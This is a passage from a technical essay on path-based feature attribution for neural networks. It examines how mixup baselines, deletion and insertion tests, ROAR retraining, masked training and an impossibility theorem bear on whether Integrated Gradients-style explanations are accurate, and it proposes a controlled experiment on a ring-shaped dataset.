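The score would rise evenly along the path, with no flat stretch. But this is a single equation at each blend, and a 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 gradients for it to constrain. It fixes their weighted sum and leaves the division among the features open. (The total over the whole path was never in doubt, since both ends are real examples.)

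If two features are equal in every training example, they are also equal in any blend of two examples. The models (x₁ + x₂)/2 + c · (x₁ − x₂) therefore fit the mixup training data equally well for every c, but their attributions still depend on c.

Blends from many different pairs do add some information, because the lines between the paired examples run in many directions. How much they add depends on the dimension of the data. The generated digits have 10 dimensions and 1,024 pixels, so two examples and a fraction take 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 numbers to specify, and all possible blends cover at most 21 dimensions. They don't constrain the slopes in the other thousand or so directions.

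The blended label is also not obviously right. Suppose the four yes-or-no inputs of model A are the training data. Mixup's target at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 when the point is a blend of (0, 0) and (1, 1), but 0 when it is a blend of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both pairs are equally common, the model's best prediction there is 0.25, which matches neither target.

A related conflict, called manifold intrusion, occurs when a blend falls where its mixed label does not fit. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* shows that blends of distant examples from one class can lie outside the region that the class occupies, and it gives such pairs less weight in training. This is sensible for accuracy, but EG draws its baselines from the whole dataset, so most of its queries are blends of the distant pairs that this training gives less weight.

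In text, the mismatch between blended inputs and their mixed labels seems to be common. *inversedMixup* (2026) turns blended embeddings back into sentences so that people can judge their labels. The mixed label often failed to fit the sentence, whatever the proportions of the blend, so the paper has a language model assign each sentence a single label instead. Mixup therefore makes a model's output at a fractional input predictable, but that output partly reflects a labelling convention.

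Training with mixup also produces a different model, which is a problem only if the deployed network was trained without it. The explanations then describe a substitute that may work differently inside. *FMix* (2020) reports a Grad-CAM-based score of 146 for ordinary networks and 162 for networks trained with mixup, which suggests that more of a network's early features contribute to its decisions after mixup. *Understanding Data Augmentation from a Robustness Perspective* (2023) compares how strongly input features interact in networks trained with mixup and other techniques. Neither the score nor the interaction strength is a path attribution, so these results don't show whether mixup makes EG maps more accurate.

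The attribution penalties that Erion and colleagues use do affect how the network divides credit, because they directly train its gradients at the blends. But they push that division towards a pattern the developer chose in advance. If a network trained to produce smooth maps produces one, the training worked, but the map doesn't show how an ordinary network would have divided the credit.

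## How can one tell whether one path explains the model better than another?

Most of the evidence for the new paths and baselines comes from deletion and insertion scores. These scores are problematic because the tests that produce them also query the model at inputs unlike its training data.

### Deletion and insertion, step by step

A deletion test replaces the features of an input x, from the highest attribution to the lowest, with their values in a test baseline x''. The result is the average of the model's scores before the first replacement and after each one, and lower is better:

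(1/(n + 1)) · Σₖ f(x with its top k features taken from x''), with k running from 0 to n

An insertion test starts from x'' and restores the features in the same order, so a higher average is better. A full test on a 224 by 224 colour image would take 150,529 queries. Schut and colleagues record the score at 200 evenly spaced points and join them with straight lines.

These tests use only whole-subset inputs, so they cannot check what the model does at fractional ones. They also use only the order of the attributions. On model C, the gentle slope with a ripple, IG gives 3.64 and −2.64, while Guided IG gives 0.55 and 0.45. Both methods rank feature 1 first, so the tests record the same scores for each (1, 0.5 and 0), and both maps get 0.5.

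The tests are also circular. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels in each of 150 photographs, 100 pixels at a time. The score fell further with IG's ranking than with the gradient's. But this test also made them wary of blacked-out pixels, since the score might fall simply because "the network has never seen anything like it in training". Someone who doubts IG because it queries strange images has the same reason to doubt this test. The result also depends on the choice of x''. In Schut and colleagues' comparison, the best map for each test baseline was always one made with that same baseline.

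Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar images can reduce a model's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed. A ranking could therefore do well in a deletion test because removing its top pixels quickly makes the image unfamiliar, even if those pixels contain little information.

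### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") that avoids this confusion. They computed attributions for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained five new networks from random weights on each altered dataset. If the ranking is good, the new networks' accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. They tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs.

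IG, with 25 steps from a black baseline, did worse than a random ranking at every level on all three datasets. The plain gradient did too, although it uses no fractional inputs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both combine 15 noisy maps, the first by averaging their squares and the second by taking their variance. Squaring a single IG map before ranking its pixels put IG slightly ahead of random, so part of IG's failure came from the ranking rule, which puts pixels with large negative attributions last.

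Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates different networks from the one the attributions explain, but they argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the ROAR score as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

The difference matters when features are redundant. Suppose two features are always equal and the model is f = x₁. Removing either feature and retraining produces an equally accurate network that uses the other. ROAR therefore gives the same score to a map that credits feature 1, which the model uses, as to one that credits feature 2, which it ignores. It cannot detect the undetermined slopes that make attributions arbitrary even on a realistic path.

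Redundancy also makes poor ROAR results hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, when IG chose which pixels to remove, the retrained model's accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. IG may have chosen unimportant pixels, or important ones whose neighbours contained the same information.

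### Training on masked inputs

A second repair is to change the model before explaining it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of Hooker and colleagues' reasoning. They argue that when a single trained model's score falls, the cause is unambiguous, because replacing the features changed the prediction. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

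Their own objection is that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends largely on its random starting weights and the developer's settings, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a network learns the sentiment of single words, and an explanation replaces the word with a mask token, a symbol that stands for missing text. Every explanation then depends on the network's output for a bare mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment training.

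Hase and colleagues therefore add a second copy of each training text that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, hides the rest, and leaves the label unchanged. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on texts with removed words by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement also mattered in networks trained in the usual way. In one such network, setting removed words to the zero vector lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did.

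They then scored explanations on both kinds of network by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the network's loss of confidence when only the top-ranked words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is its loss of confidence when those words are removed, so higher is better.

| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
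|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, IG | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ, IG | 20.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| BoolQ, random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |

Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best. It beats IG everywhere in the table, but it optimises the same quantity that the test measures. Its comprehensiveness on BoolQ falls by 24 points after masked training. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make these scores easier to optimise, because more words can be found whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1.

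With this repair, the explanation describes the network trained with masking. That is the right network to explain if the developer deploys it, and masked training lowers accuracy only slightly. If the deployed network was trained in the usual way, the explanation describes a different network from the one in use.

Masked training also changes what the model computes. A network trained to predict the original label from a twentieth of the words does best by estimating each label's probability given those words. Its subset function therefore moves towards the conditional version, which is true to the data.

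For path methods, masked training fixes the problem only at the corners of the cube, because its inputs have each word either present or absent, never partly present. It therefore could not distinguish model A from model B.

### Cleaner maps

Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, because the blurring is done without using the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, used this fact to test ROAR. They made 81 comparisons between blurred and unblurred maps, covering three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. Blurring improved the score in 76 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 under ROAD, a variant that Rong and colleagues designed to reduce ROAR's biases. Some of the differences were small.

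The cause seems to be the shape of the removed region. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%. Neither choice of pixels depends on a model. Removing scattered pixels leaves their neighbours in place, whereas removing a rectangle can delete a whole head or wing. Across the unblurred maps, a simple measure of each map's roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy at a given removal level.

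Paths through a generator tend to give smoother maps, and this smoothness could improve their ROAR results even if their attributions were no more accurate. Song and colleagues expect the same problem in other tests that alter the input, but they did not measure it for ordinary deletion tests.

Agreement with an object's outline is even weaker evidence, because a map that filled in the outline without using the model would score perfectly. When Sundararajan and colleagues measured how much attribution fell inside hand-drawn boxes, they kept only photographs in which blacking out the box lowered the score a lot. This made it more likely that the network was using the object, but they noted that context can matter too. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted the leaf. If the network uses the leaf, a map that leaves it out is less accurate, even though it matches the butterfly's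 outline more closely.

Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that they spent much of their time looking at maps, and that this is open to cherry-picking. Looking at maps can still help with debugging. If a map highlights a watermark, researchers can run an experiment to find out whether the network uses it, which the map alone does not show.

### Tests with a known answer

If an experimenter builds the data, the right answer can be known in advance. But an answer about the data is not always an answer about the model. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on 16 artificial features, of which only the first four contained any signal:

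x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label 1 if z > 0

Here only the first four entries of a are nonzero, z is the signal, and η is noise that affects all 16 features. They fitted a linear model and then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that carry no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the four informative features. They took this as proof that the test without retraining is misleading.

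However, the original model does use those twelve features. They measure the noise η, so the best linear model gives them weights that subtract it from the other four. Removing them leaves that noise in the prediction and makes the model less accurate. This order is the worst one for locating the signal, but the fall in accuracy is a correct finding about this model.

Planted features avoid this if the experimenter confirms that the network relies on them. Sturmfels and colleagues hid the label in the corner of each digit, then removed the corner to check that the network relied on it. A map that misses such a feature is wrong. But a planted feature that works alone is of little help in choosing a path, because paths differ mainly in how they divide credit among features that interact. For model A, no experiment can show whether 0.5 and 0.5 is more correct than 1/3 and 2/3, because each pair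 is the exact result for its own path.

Additive functions provide a sharper test. If f is a sum of one-feature functions fⱼ, the attribution of feature j along any path γ from x' to x is

∫₀¹ fⱼ'(γⱼ(t)) · γⱼ'(t) dt = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x'ⱼ)

For an additive function, attributions don't depend on the path, and BShap gives the same attributions. If a network trained on such a function gives different attributions on two paths, the difference must come from errors in what the network learned along those paths or from numerical error.

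### An impossibility theorem

Even a method that is exactly right in this sense may fail to answer a user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider questions about how the model behaves near the input. One is recourse, or whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the score. Another is whether a feature is spurious, such as whether the score responds at all to small changes in a watermark.

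The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that in an additive model, each feature's attribution must equal what the method would give to that feature's part of the model alone. The theorem also requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and a class of models, such as ordinary ReLU networks, that is rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions.

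Suppose a user must decide from the attribution whether the score rises or falls with a feature. Specificity is the user's chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of being right about a falling one, both in the worst case. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so nobody can guarantee better than guessing from the attribution alone.

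An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider two models over the range from 0.9 to 1.1. The first rises with slope 1 through the point (1, 1), and the second falls with slope −1 through the same point. Their behaviour outside the range is unconstrained, so let both equal 0.5 when the feature is 0 and run in a straight line to the edge of the range. By completeness, the attribution is f(1) − f(0) = 0.5 for both models, although increasing the feature near the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Changing f(0) can give the attribution any value without changing the behaviour near the input. Adding features that the model ignores makes no difference, because the second property reduces the problem to this one.

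The result therefore depends on the model's behaviour far from the input, but the points there need not be off-distribution. The training data could cover the whole range from 0 to 1.1 and completely determine both models, in which case a more realistic path would not help.

A method that is wrong in the worst case may still be right on average, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the models a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. Their printed conditions do not guarantee this. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs differ in only about 2% of cases. The result holds if the baselines average zero.

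Their experiments are better evidence about trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. IG and SHAP, a Shapley method with baselines from the training data, performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and other local methods often did better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

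Querying the model directly does answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries can show whether a model responds to small changes in ten watermark pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The calculation assumes that the model's output never changes faster than its input.

Schut and colleagues reply that the theorem does not cover every task. Their method is complete and linear, at least on average over its random draws, and it still did very well on deletion tests. That evidence is weak because a deletion test closely resembles their method. But the reply is right in principle, because in an additive model fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x'ⱼ) is exactly how much the output would fall if feature j went all the way back to its baseline value. The theorem applies when people use that difference to answer a different question, about small changes near the input.

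### Does the theorem cover paths that depend on the model?

The paths in Guided IG and Geodesic IG depend on the model, so these methods violate the usual linearity axiom, which requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of their attributions. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Guided IG gives attributions of 1 and 0 for the model x₁² · x₂, and 0 and 5 for the model 5x₂. The axiom therefore requires 1 and 5 for their sum, x₁² · x₂ + 5x₂. But in the combined model, feature 2 has the larger gradient throughout, so Guided IG moves feature 1 first, while x₂ is still 0. This gives attributions of 0 and 6, so feature 1's attribution falls from 1 to 0 even though the added term does not involve feature 1.

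The theorem still applies to the method despite this failure, because Bilodeau and colleagues' version of linearity restricts only additive models. For those models, the integral above gives the same attributions along any path, even one that depends on the model. Any path method with exact endpoints and an exact integral therefore meets both conditions, and so does EG, because it averages such attributions over baselines.

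The theorem also does not cover Integrated Decision Gradients, which loses completeness by reweighting the path, or some generator methods, which lose it by running between reconstructions instead of the real baseline and input. This does not make them reliable, because if the baseline's reconstruction is still far from the input, changing the model near that reconstruction changes the attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the input, as before.

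### A fair comparison

To find out whether a path that stays near the data reduces distortion, one should hold the model, baseline and input fixed and vary only the path. Two features are enough for a first version. Suppose the training examples fill a quarter of a ring, at distances between 0.8 and 1.2 from the origin and with both features positive or zero. The true function is

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₂² − x₁

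The baseline is (1, 0) and the input is (0, 1), so both endpoints lie well within the data. The function is additive, so the correct attributions are 1 and 3 on every path. The ring must have width because data on a thin curve would not determine the slopes across the curve, and the formula could not then serve as the known answer.

The distance of each path from the data follows from geometry and does not depend on the network:

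| Path | Share of the path outside the data | Greatest distance from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Arc of radius 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Straight line (IG) | 53% | 0.09 |
| Feature 2 first, through (1, 1) | 34% | 0.21 |
| Feature 1 first, through (0, 0) | 80% | 0.80 |

Averaging the last two paths gives BShap, so the same experiment compares fractional and whole-subset inputs.

One would train, say, 50 networks from different starting weights and compute every attribution with enough gradients to make numerical error negligible. For any one network, the paths can differ only in how they split the total among the features. A path's average error over the 50 networks shows whether it tends to give one feature too much of the total. The spread of the errors shows how much the attributions depend on the starting weights, a dependence that Hase and colleagues object to. The score should use the sizes of the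 attributions, which a deletion test would discard.

A second group of networks would train on the same number of examples, spread over a square that contains all four paths. If the arc's advantage over the straight line disappears in that group, the missing data caused the advantage.

Adding an interaction such as x₁ · x₂ makes the correct answer depend on the path. The straight line should then give 0.5 and 3.5, the route through (0, 0) should give 1 and 3, and the route through (1, 1) should give 0 and 4. The test has to compare each path's result with the formula's attribution along the same path, or it would count a difference in convention as an error. This also works for Guided IG, where the network's gradients determine the path and the formula's attribution is then computed along it.

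A version with images needs a known manifold and a known function. Digits produced by a generator, like those Bordt and colleagues used, would provide the manifold, and a label computed from a few measured properties of each digit could provide the function. The images would need enough added variation across the manifold to determine the slopes there. Smooth maps can score better for reasons unrelated to the model, so one should also report each map's roughness, as Song and colleagues recommend, and repeat the comparison after applying the same blur to every map.
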